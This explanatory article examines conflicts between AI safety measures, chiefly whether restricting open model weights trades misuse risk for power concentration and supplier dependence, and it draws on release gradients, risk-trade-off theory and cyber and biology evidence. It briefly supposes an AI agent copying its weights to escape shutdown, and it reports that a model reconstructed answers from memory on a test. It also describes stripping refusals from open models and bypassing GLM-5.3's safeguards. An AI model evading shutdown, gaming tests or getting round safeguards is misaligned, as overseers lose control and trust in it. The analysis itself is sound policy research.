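# Conflicts between AI safety measures: restricting open weights, widening access, and how to choose and order policies

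## Background: open weights, access and the aims of AI safety measures

An AI safety measure is a deliberate action by a developer, a government or another body to lower a risk from artificial intelligence. For example, a developer may test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it, or a government may require companies to guard a model's files against theft. A measure aimed at one risk can raise another. A prominent case is the dispute over open weights, which concerns whether companies should publish the files that let anyone run a powerful model on their own machines. Publishing them makes it harder to stop people from using the model to do harm, but withholding them leaves the model under the control of the company that built it and of any government with authority over that company.

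### Model weights and what a copy allows

A computer stores a language model as a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. To run the model, the computer converts a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many successive layers, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Training software sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps until the model predicts its training text well.

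After training, a model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without asking its developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. A hospital might do this to adapt a model to clinical notes, while someone else might do it to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

*Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), gave the usual definitions. A model has open weights when anyone may download and run the trained weights. An open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that others can replicate it or study how it was made. Models such as Claude and GPT are neither. Customers use them through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. The weights stay on those servers, where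 the developer can log requests, filter them and turn customers away.

Companies often call a model "open source" when they have published only its weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for open software. None included the account of training data that the definition requires. Fuller release is possible, and Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national model.

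Permission to download a model does not mean that a person can run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, these take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each and 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each, still far more than a consumer graphics card can hold. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues more generally that release determines only whether a component is available and to whom, while access also depends on resources, on how easy the system is to use, and on whether it is useful to people. The largest models can therefore mostly be run only by organisations that have a server cluster or can afford to rent one.

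### Release as a range of options

There are several levels of access between secrecy and full publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. The examples below show how each developer first released its system; some systems have since moved to a different level.

| Level | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Early example |
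|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know that the system exists | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use each version as it comes out | The timing and size of each step | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months of 2019 |
| Hosted | Type requests into a website or app | The interface, the filters and the accounts | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tune | Rate limits, monitoring and the power to cut users off | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
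| Downloadable | Run and modify the weights | The licence, and any components kept back | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Study or rebuild the system from its data and code | Very little | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

With each step down the table, outside researchers can examine more and the developer can prevent less. Solaiman treats gating, or choosing who may use the model, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Gating works best when the model stays on the developer's servers, because once approved users have the file, the developer can't see whether they pass it on.

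Stability AI first hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers and others it approved case by case, and those leaked within about a week, as Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) recount in *Democratising AI*. They conclude that a release policy should be judged by its likely effect rather than its stated intent.

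The gradient is still a fair description of practice in late 2026. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API in October and published the weights about two weeks later, which moved it from the fourth level to the fifth. At the restricted end, Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to some enterprise customers. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), it is the same underlying model as the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2, but with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

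### Four meanings of democratisation

Advocates of open weights often say that they "democratise" AI. The word covers several aims, and speakers seldom specify which they mean. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined machine-learning papers and found that, of those that took democratisation as a theme, 75% gave no goal for it and 59% did not explain what would bring it about. The stated goals were mainly wider access and use.

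Seger and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "democratising AI". Democratising use makes it easier for many people to benefit from AI tools, for instance by lowering prices or designing simpler interfaces. Democratising development lets more people help to build the systems, as when over 1,000 volunteers produced BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising profits means sharing the wealth that AI brings to the companies that control it. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would bind a company to donate part of its profits in any year when they exceeded a large share of world output, such as 1%. Democratising governance gives the people affected by AI more influence over decisions about how it is built, used and shared.

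Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how far open weights can advance the first two without the fourth. Moonshot's licence lets people use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports. The company also set the terms, which require a separate agreement from any company that sells the model as a service and bills more than $20 million a year, and require the largest products to display the model's name. To limit malicious use, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training, which by its own figures cut the model's score on one internal test from 90.5% to 81%. That may have been a sensible precaution, but the millions of people it could affect had no vote on it or on whether to release the weights.

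A defender of open release could reply that downloading is itself a form of self-government, because each holder decides what to do with their copy. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, made a similar argument when he objected to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling the technology. Seger and colleagues answer that his argument is about who holds the technology and doesn't settle who should decide on its release. If the affected public preferred restriction, democratic governance would require limits on access, which would conflict with democratising use and development. In that case they give governance priority, because they think the other three forms of democratisation are worth having only where they match what affected people want.

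That ranking is easier to accept in principle than to apply, because downloaded weights cross borders and, as Seger and colleagues concede, existing democratic institutions don't reach beyond democratic societies. They suggest panels chosen by lot, from the whole world if necessary. Some companies have run smaller trials. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, cite Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as first steps towards involving the public in such decisions. Anthropic keeps its leading models closed, and Moonshot published weights without involving the public, so a company can do either without the other.

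### Four harms that measures aim to prevent

The argument over access turns on four harms, and a measure can reduce one while leaving the others untouched or making them worse.

Misuse is the intentional use of AI to cause harm. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug-discovery tool that someone could repurpose to find toxins for chemical weapons.

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their overseers' intentions in ways the overseers cannot correct. For example, an AI agent could copy its own weights to outside servers to escape a shutdown and keep running there.

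Power concentration means a small group uses AI to gain power that others can no longer check. Anthropic's control over who may use Mythos 5.2 would become an example if defending computer networks came to require such models and no regulator, court or rival supplier could contest the company's choices.

The fourth harm is dependence on a supplier who can withdraw access. It affects people and organisations that have built their work around a model whose weights they do not hold. TecAdmin lists the retirement of Claude Fable 5.2 as "not before 9 November 2027", and a business that still relies on the model after that date will need a replacement whenever Anthropic retires it.

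Dependence on a supplier is different from power concentration, though the two are easily confused. A small firm can suffer badly when a model is withdrawn, even in a market with many competing suppliers where no one has unchecked power. Open weights directly address dependence, since a supplier cannot recall a file from a customer's own servers. Their effect on power concentration is less certain, because training the next model still requires data and computing infrastructure that few organisations have.

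### Open models in late 2026

How much these harms matter depends partly on how capable the downloadable models are. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest of these by several measures. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models for download, in early November. The model came first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, which bases its ranking on real working sessions, including more than 17,500 with this model.

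Other Chinese companies make many of its competitors: Zhipu's GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen family. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in the same week as Moonshot, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Amazon has an open-weight model called Ergo. A company can publish the weights of one model and withhold those of the next. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, for example, launched on 16 November and is available only through an API.

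The top closed models remain ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 65 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. On 1 September Mozilla had found a gap of only three points between the best open model and the closed leader. The two gaps are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index between the two dates, partly to stop developers from training on the test. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also released new flagship models in November. Both changes put the open models further behind, but the totals do not show how much each contributed.

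Other measures show a narrower gap. Arena ranks models by asking users to vote between anonymous answers. In its ranking for 23–29 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and the highest-ranked Chinese model, Moonshot's older Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). On the standard scale for such scores, a 39-point difference means that voters would prefer the Google model in about 56 of every 100 direct comparisons. However, votes measure what users like and may miss differences on hard tasks that few users attempt.

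In Moonshot's own tests, the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models varied by task. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, it scored 74.7 against GPT-6 Astra's 100, possibly in part because Moonshot had removed cybersecurity data. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December.

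### The central conflict

The strongest argument for restricting the most capable weights is that publishing them is irreversible. A company can cut off a customer or shut down a server, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, even if the model turns out to help users build weapons or to evade human oversight. Advocates of wide access reply that restriction concentrates power, which may be just as hard to reverse. If only a few companies and governments hold the most capable systems, they decide who may use them, for what purposes and at what price, and everyone else loses the independent means to inspect those systems, build alternatives or resist the people who control them.

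## How one safety measure can raise another risk

In risk analysis, the target risk is the one a measure aims to lower, and a countervailing risk is one that the measure creates or raises. The terms come from work on health, transport and the environment. According to United States government figures cited in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998), passenger-side car airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Wiener, a legal scholar, thinks regulation has almost surely done more good than harm, but that regulators could do better if they looked for side effects.

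### Four mechanisms

Some safety measures lower one risk and raise another through the same mechanism. Restricting open weights, for example, lets a developer cut off attackers, but also critics and rivals. A smaller example is how much a chatbot says about methods of attack. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they asked what a hostile coworker might do to them, it listed tactics that a bully could use just as well.

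They then proved that, under certain conditions, even a cleverer answer could not always avoid the problem. In their model, a defender and an attacker play a game in which whatever one gains the other loses. Each has a best strategy, but finding it may take more computation than either can manage, so an AI system offers advice that both can read. Once the attacker knows the defender's best strategy, he can find his own by solving a set of linear equations, which is much easier than starting from nothing. Public advice that always lets the defender find her best strategy therefore always lets the attacker find his. The result covers only pure conflicts and the most helpful advice possible. It doesn't measure how much harm a slightly less helpful answer would avoid.

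Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out in *Position* that training a model to invent fewer facts reduces misinformation but also makes the model more competent. This worries researchers who fear that a capable system could one day evade its overseers.

People can also respond to a restriction by shifting to behavior it doesn't cover. Esty, in *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), describes how this weakened American fuel-economy rules. Efficient cars cost less to run, so people drove more. The rules also made new cars more expensive, which gave people a reason to keep their older, less efficient ones longer.

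*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes how two researchers in 2021 reversed the scoring in an AI drug-discovery program so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. In a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such programs only through an API that filters toxic outputs and logs who requested what. However, the researchers had built theirs from public data and software. Someone whom the API turned away could do the same, and their use would then go unlogged. Anderljung and Hazell accept this but still favour the restriction, because fewer people could build a model than could use one. Whether they are right depends on how many would-be attackers give up and how many switch to an unmonitored model, and they measure neither.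 With open weights, switching may be easier still, because people can often download a ready-made substitute.

Third, one measure can remove something another needs. Anderljung and Hazell warn that if developers deny academics access to frontier models for fear of misuse, society loses much of its ability to examine those models and find their limits. Secrecy about safeguards has a similar effect. They observe that methods for detecting misuse often work best when few people know the details. But an outside auditor needs those details to judge whether a company's monitoring works and whether it cuts off the wrong people.

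Finally, safety measures compete for money, staff and political support. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, consider public funding for alignment, defined as technical work to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Much of that work also makes the systems more useful, so companies already have reason to pay for it. Public money may then replace private money and leave neglected research unfunded. Technical progress can also weaken political support for other measures. If it gives a false sense of security, governments may not take steps such as requiring a licence to develop the most advanced systems.

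Policymakers cannot easily resolve the conflict by dropping one of the aims. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts over several rounds, found that they placed the centralisation of power among the most important AI risks, along with weapons and cyberattacks. They gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030.

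### Conflicts that better design removes

Some of these conflicts can be reduced. Wiener draws the choice as a curve, with protection against the target risk on one axis and protection against the countervailing risk on the other. The curve shows the best combinations currently achievable. Disconnecting an airbag is a move along the curve, because it saves some children but leads to the deaths of some adults. An airbag that adjusts to the occupant's size shifts the whole curve outwards, so more children and more adults survive. Wiener (2020), *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, calls such improvements "risk-superior moves" and recommends looking for them after identifying and comparing the risks.

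A conflict is only apparent if some available alternative lowers the target risk as much without raising the other. Several AI safeguards might be such alternatives. A filter that judges each request alone will stop many innocent users, but a developer can instead look at users' behaviour over many requests and investigate those who keep producing suspicious material. An invisible watermark in generated images helps social media sites label them and barely affects ordinary use. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) examines whether making AI systems more obedient also makes them more useful to malicious owners. It finds some reason to prefer governance measures, such as easing the race between developers, that plausibly lower one danger without raising the other.

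An AI system that knows who is asking can also remove a conflict. In another of Mattsson and colleagues' models, two players, one of them the defender, each search one of two places for a treasure worth 1, and split it if both find it. Without advice, each expects to get 1/2. If the system tells only the defender where the treasure is, she expects 3/4, but if it tells both players, each again expects 1/2. In some other games, the system can help the defender without identifying her by revealing part of what it knows.

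However, identifying the recipient creates a problem outside the model, because somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. If a few companies decide this for everyone, the solution to one conflict contributes to another.

### Graham and Wiener's typology

In their book *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener sorted countervailing risks by whether the new risk is of the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. The table applies their four categories to AI. The offset and substitution cases come from *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a taxonomy of what goes wrong when people work with AI systems. The other two are invented examples.

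| Category | Type of risk | People affected | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same | Same | Detailed explanations meant to help people check an AI system tire them, and they accept its errors more readily |
| Substitution | Different | Same | Extra steps that make people think before accepting an AI system's advice raise their workload and stress |
| Transfer | Same | Different | A bank filters out AI-written phishing emails, and the fraudsters turn to customers of a bank with weaker filters |
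| Transformation | Different | Different | A country withholds model weights to protect its residents from attacks, and foreign businesses become dependent on its suppliers |

One policy can belong in two rows. If businesses in the last row's country also lose access to weights, they bear both risks, and for them the policy is a substitution. The distinction matters when judging whether the policy is worth it. People who bear both risks can at least say which they would rather have. In a transfer or a transformation, one group gains safety while another bears the added risk, so even a large fall in total risk may be unfair.

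Graham and Wiener also explained why regulators overlook these effects, as Esty recounts in his review of the book. A new risk may affect people the regulator doesn't answer to, or fall outside what the law lets it consider. Recent, visible disasters also draw attention away from slow harms. The Exxon Valdez oil spill caused more alarm than burning coal, although coal's damage to the air was well documented. By the same reasoning, an agency responsible only for preventing biological attacks would have little reason to consider the businesses that restrictions on open weights leave dependent on a supplier.

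Esty thought Graham and Wiener's book was better at diagnosing the problem than at proposing remedies. He found its main advice, to "treat the whole patient", too abstract, and preferred a small expert group at the centre of government with authority over all the agencies. Graham and Wiener had been wary of handing such decisions to a "physician king". Their worry is especially relevant to AI, because unchecked central authority is one of the risks the experts would be weighing.

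### Matching instruments to targets

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen studied a related problem in the 1950s and showed that a government generally needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has numerical targets to meet.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each step of restriction on model weights cuts misuse by 2 points and raises power concentration by 1 point. A government wants to cut misuse by 4 points and keep concentration unchanged. Two steps of restriction achieve the cut in misuse but raise concentration by 2 points, and no number of steps meets both targets. Now suppose the government also appoints a regulator who can overturn a supplier's refusals, and each step of this oversight cuts concentration by 2 points and does not affect misuse. Two steps of restriction and one of oversight meet both targets.

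The instruments must be independent, meaning one can't simply reverse the other. If each step of the second instrument cut concentration by 2 but raised misuse by 4, each step would only undo two steps of restriction.

Tinbergen's rule suggests that it may be more useful to ask what to combine restriction with than whether restriction is good or bad. The rule doesn't guarantee that a suitable policy exists to combine it with. Tinbergen's calculation also assumes that the government knows what each instrument does and can use as much of it as it needs, and neither assumption is safe for AI.

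### Why part of a package can be worse than none

In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the remaining conditions may not improve matters and can make them worse. Under this theory of second best, if a good outcome needs several measures, adopting whichever ones are available can be a mistake. A polluting monopoly is a standard example. Breaking it up usually helps customers, because competing firms produce more and charge less. But if no law limits the pollution, the extra output brings more of it, and the public may end up worse off.

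A developer bears only part of the harm that its AI system might do. Making a very unsafe system somewhat safer can therefore make it worth deploying for the developer but still not for society. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley.

Suppose, for example, that deployment would be worth 10 to the developer and 20 to society as a whole. If there were an accident, the developer would lose 100 and society would lose 1,000.

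| Chance of an accident | Developer's expected gain from deploying | Does it deploy? | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 − 20 = −10 | No | 0 |
| 5% | 10 − 5 = 5 | Yes | 20 − 50 = −30 |
| 1% | 10 − 1 = 9 | Yes | 20 − 10 = 10 |

Safety research that cuts the chance of an accident from 20% to 5% makes society worse off by 30 if the developer decides to deploy because of it. The research would not cause this harm if a regulator could block the deployment. Guest and colleagues recommend giving regulators that power, among other remedies.

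They present the valley as a possibility to guard against, not as something they have observed, and they expect that public bodies can manage it well enough for alignment work to be very beneficial overall. Likewise, Lipsey and Lancaster's theory shows only that nobody can assume a partial package will help because the full package would. It doesn't show that partial packages usually fail. The same caution applies to partial reforms of institutions.

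### Comparing the two changes in harm

The mechanisms explain how a second risk can rise, but not whether the measure is still worth taking. Wiener's answer is to make the reduction in the target risk exceed the increase in countervailing risks by as much as possible. For a target risk A and a countervailing risk B, this gives a simple formula:

Change in expected harm = (rise in probability of B × harm of B) − (fall in probability of A × harm of A)

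A safety measure lowers total expected harm if it prevents more expected harm from one risk than it adds through another. Suppose a restriction on model weights cuts the yearly probability of a catastrophic misuse from 2% to 1%, but raises the yearly probability of a dangerous concentration of power from 1% to 1.5%. If the misuse would do 100 units of harm, the restriction prevents an average of 1 unit a year. If the concentration of power would do 200 units of harm, the restriction also adds an average of 1 unit a year, so total expected harm doesn't change. The total would fall by half a unit a year if the concentration of power did 100 units of harm, and rise by 1 unit a year if it did 400.

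Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the policy, because only one of them thinks a concentration of power would be more than twice as bad as a catastrophic misuse. That judgement depends largely on how long each harm lasts. A concentration that did only 20 units of harm a year would reach the break-even figure if it lasted ten years.

The answer is just as sensitive to probabilities that are hard to estimate. If the restriction raised the chance of concentration by only a tenth of a percentage point, the break-even harm would be 1,000. With an increase of a full point, it would be 100. The formula also treats the two events as separate, although a misuse catastrophe might lead a government to take emergency powers. And it includes only two risks, while most measures affect more. Some measures also bring unplanned benefits, and Wiener wants those counted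 as well. He doesn't ask regulators to trace every side effect, since analysis takes time and money.

### Misuse against beneficial use

A restriction also prevents ordinary use, and the formula leaves out the value of that use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, because nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses of AI also hinders good ones.

To compare interventions, Anderljung and Hazell divide the path from an AI system to a harm into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. First, someone obtains the capabilities they need, then the misuse causes harm, and afterwards others respond. For phishing, a developer could limit who uses its language model, an email provider could filter out the messages, and the police could prosecute the sender. Capabilities include things other than AI. For chemical weapons, they think that screening orders at companies that synthesise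 chemicals probably matters more than restricting the AI software.

They measure the tradeoff by multiplying two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total value of the uses:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

The Targetedness Ratio compares what the intervention does to each:

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

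If the product is above 1, the intervention prevents more harm than the value it destroys. (Their text at one point defines targetedness the other way up, but this version, from their equation, is the one that works.)

Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI classifier that recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Suppose a misuse filter had the same error rates and blocked everything it flagged. Its Targetedness Ratio would be about 2.9 (26% divided by 9%). If one request in a thousand were a misuse, the filter would be worth having only if the average misuse did at least about 350 times as much harm as the average legitimate use did good. Requests for help with nerve agents would easily meet that threshold, but requests for rude jokes would not.

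Interventions early in the chain tend to be less targeted because the people making them know less. A developer who sees the question "what are the most effective ways to hack this network?" can't tell whether it comes from a criminal or from the network's own security staff. After an attack, investigators know what the person did with the answer. Early interventions can also block whole categories of use. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell's summary of their paper, gives the example of a model that isn't allowed to write about violence at all and so can't help with a crime novel.

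They therefore prefer measures at later stages where possible, and think restrictions on capabilities are most warranted when some or all of three conditions hold: the harm from misuse is very large, later measures don't work well enough, and the capability can be restricted without blocking most legitimate use. Nuclear weapons meet the first two because they are vastly destructive and hard to defend against, which is why governments try to stop them from spreading. Toxin prediction comes close to meeting all three, because an API could refuse to give most people highly toxic outputs but make exceptions for approved researchers.

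This framework works well for judging whether a filter is too crude, but less well for the dispute over open weights. The main downside it counts is the value of lost use. A company could serve every legitimate customer well, and score highly on targetedness, while gaining power over all of them. Anderljung and Hazell allow for wider side effects, such as the loss of academic scrutiny, and a government could count power concentration among them. It would then need the same uncertain estimates as the net-harm formula.

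### An experiment on defences inside language models

Most of the cases so far rest on argument or on invented numbers. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) measured side effects directly in *From Defender to Devil?*, though in models rather than policy. They took 14 language models that other researchers had altered to reduce a particular risk, using 12 defence strategies in all, and compared each with its original. Five of the models had been altered to improve safety, meaning to reduce harmful content, four to improve fairness and five to protect privacy. Some defences retrained the model on preferred answers or made it unlearn selected material. Others edited particular weights, or added noise during training to protect individual records.

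Meng and colleagues scored every model on nine measures, three for each kind of risk. For privacy, for example, they tested whether the model refused requests for personal information and whether it would complete real email addresses from its training data. They ran each test five times before and after the defence and calculated the percentage change in the average score. A statistically significant rise in a risk that the defence had not aimed at counted as a conflict, and a significant fall as a synergy. Adding up the results in their tables gives these totals:

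| Aim of the defence | Side effects measured | Conflicts | Synergies | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 30 | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| Fairness | 24 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Privacy | 30 | 16 | 3 | 11 |
| All | 84 | 53 | 10 | 21 |

Fairness defences had the most consistent side effects. All four made the model worse on every privacy measure, and leaks of email addresses rose by 18% to 71%. All four also made it refuse fewer harmful requests but more harmless ones.

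Three of the five safety defences made the model better at refusing direct requests for private information, one of them by 83%, but the models with those three defences also leaked more email addresses. A developer who tested only for refusals would have concluded that privacy had improved.

Meng and colleagues trace the conflicts to a small number of units inside the models that push two risks in opposite directions. In one model they found 26 such units linking fairness and privacy. Applying a defence usually shifted these units' activity in the direction that matched the change in risk. They conclude that a defence against one risk "inevitably" disturbs others. This overstates their results, because more than a third of the side effects they measured were harmless or helpful.

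The percentages can also mislead, because a large relative change can be a small absolute one. For example, a leak rate that goes from 1% to 2% has risen by 100%. Repeating a test five times on the same model shows that the result is stable for that model, but not that the defence would have the same effect on another. The experiment also left out filters outside the model, which a company could use to catch the leaks.

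Even a perfect version of this experiment would not show that AI policies conflict. The side effects arose because two behaviours depended on the same weights. Policies such as a limit on downloads and a competition law instead affect each other through people, who may switch suppliers, lobby for exemptions or build their own models, and a government can adjust a rule when it sees this happening. A set of defences that researchers happened to publish also cannot show how often laws conflict. The method of measuring risks that a defence was not aimed at can still be applied to policy. For a restriction on weights, this would mean recording misuse, users' movement to other models and suppliers' power over their customers, before and after the restriction.

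## What restricting open weights prevents and what it shifts elsewhere

When a developer withholds a model's weights, whoever hosts the model can watch for misuse and stop it. How much harm this prevents depends on how much the model would have helped people who want to misuse it and whether they can find a substitute.

### What a host can do

Suppose a criminal uses a hosted model to break into company networks. His requests go through the host's servers, where software can screen each one and refuse it before the model answers. If he words his requests innocently enough to get through, the host still has a record of them. Staff who spot a suspicious pattern can close his account, look for related accounts and report him to the police. They can also fix the safeguard he got past, and the fix applies to everyone at once because all customers use the host's copy.

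Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cyber operations that the company found and disrupted over six months. The people behind them used Claude and included suspected state-sponsored groups and ordinary criminals. Anthropic also found users whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used the findings to improve its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hosting did not prevent these people from using Claude, and a host can only report the misuse it notices.

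None of these steps works on a downloaded copy. Requests go to the user's own machine, so the developer has no record of them and no account to close. If the developer publishes a corrected version, someone misusing the model can keep the old one. Developers do train open models to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can remove the refusals cheaply, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a label for such altered copies. Researchers are working on safeguards that would keep working after release, but none is reliable yet.

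In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) objects that closed models share this weakness. Researchers have removed the refusals of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, so he thinks restricting downloads does nothing about the underlying problem. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training examples, test the altered model and withdraw the service, none of which it can do once the customer has the weights.

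Cloud companies also host open models and can screen requests as a developer would. A customer who dislikes the screening can move to a less careful company, or rent servers and install the model himself. If he runs the model himself, the cloud company knows how much computing he uses but usually not what he asks.

### Evidence on cyberattacks

The best-documented case of a dangerous open model is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, launched in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits on its own. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to make the software do something its makers meant to prevent, such as hand over a user's files. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which in April had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with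 the same ability. Anthropic gave that model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* report the results of Anthropic's tests. The table lists them alongside the results of a test by Irregular, an AI security firm, as reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

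| Tester and task | GLM-5.3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: build an exploit for part of the Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic: take full control of a running program | 4% of tasks | Mythos: 6%; Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 0% |
| Irregular: complete a multi-stage attack on a simulated network | 3 of 13 scenarios, at least once each | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a similar but not identical test |

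On the Chrome task, a difference of six successes in 410 attempts is small enough to be chance.

Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu's official version of the model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, but a version that Anthropic had altered refused only 6% of them.

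Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells closed models, competes with cheaper Chinese ones and is preparing to go public. Its main claim nevertheless agrees with an assessment that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published twelve days earlier. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, and The Straits Times reported that the government estimated it was about four months behind the leading American systems. Mythos Preview came out about four months before GLM-5.3, so the two accounts are consistent.

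Earlier open models had already been catching up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Success in a test does not show that an attacker would succeed against a defended network, because Anthropic ran its tests in isolated environments and Irregular simulated its networks. Memory may also have inflated some scores. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed. The model might do worse on private software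 it had never seen. Memory is less likely to have helped in another of Anthropic's trials, in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer.

There is also little public sign of damage so far. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and developers have no logs from downloaded models that could connect them to an attack. However, a security consultant told reporters in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could turn GLM-5.2 to hacking, according to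 Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

### Evidence on biology

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of whether language models from mid-2025 help novices with laboratory biology. Among 153 participants, the researchers found no significant difference on the primary endpoint, the outcome chosen in advance to judge the trial.

The trial is valuable because participants had to do the laboratory work, whereas many tests only ask a model questions about it. But a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove the models had no effect. Suppose 5% of novices would complete a task unaided and a model doubled this to 10%. With about 75 people in each group, we would expect roughly four to succeed without the model and eight with it, and a gap of that size often arises by chance. The trial also can't show how much a trained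 biologist would gain, or how much anyone would gain from models released a year later.

The trial gives little reason to believe that withholding the weights of mid-2025 models would have stopped many novices from making biological weapons. The evidence of danger is stronger for cyberattacks, partly because a model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, whereas someone making a biological weapon still has to obtain the materials and handle them correctly.

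### How switching reduces the benefit

A simple formula shows how far displacement, or switching to another model, weakens a restriction:

Effective reduction = nominal reduction × share of misusers who do not switch

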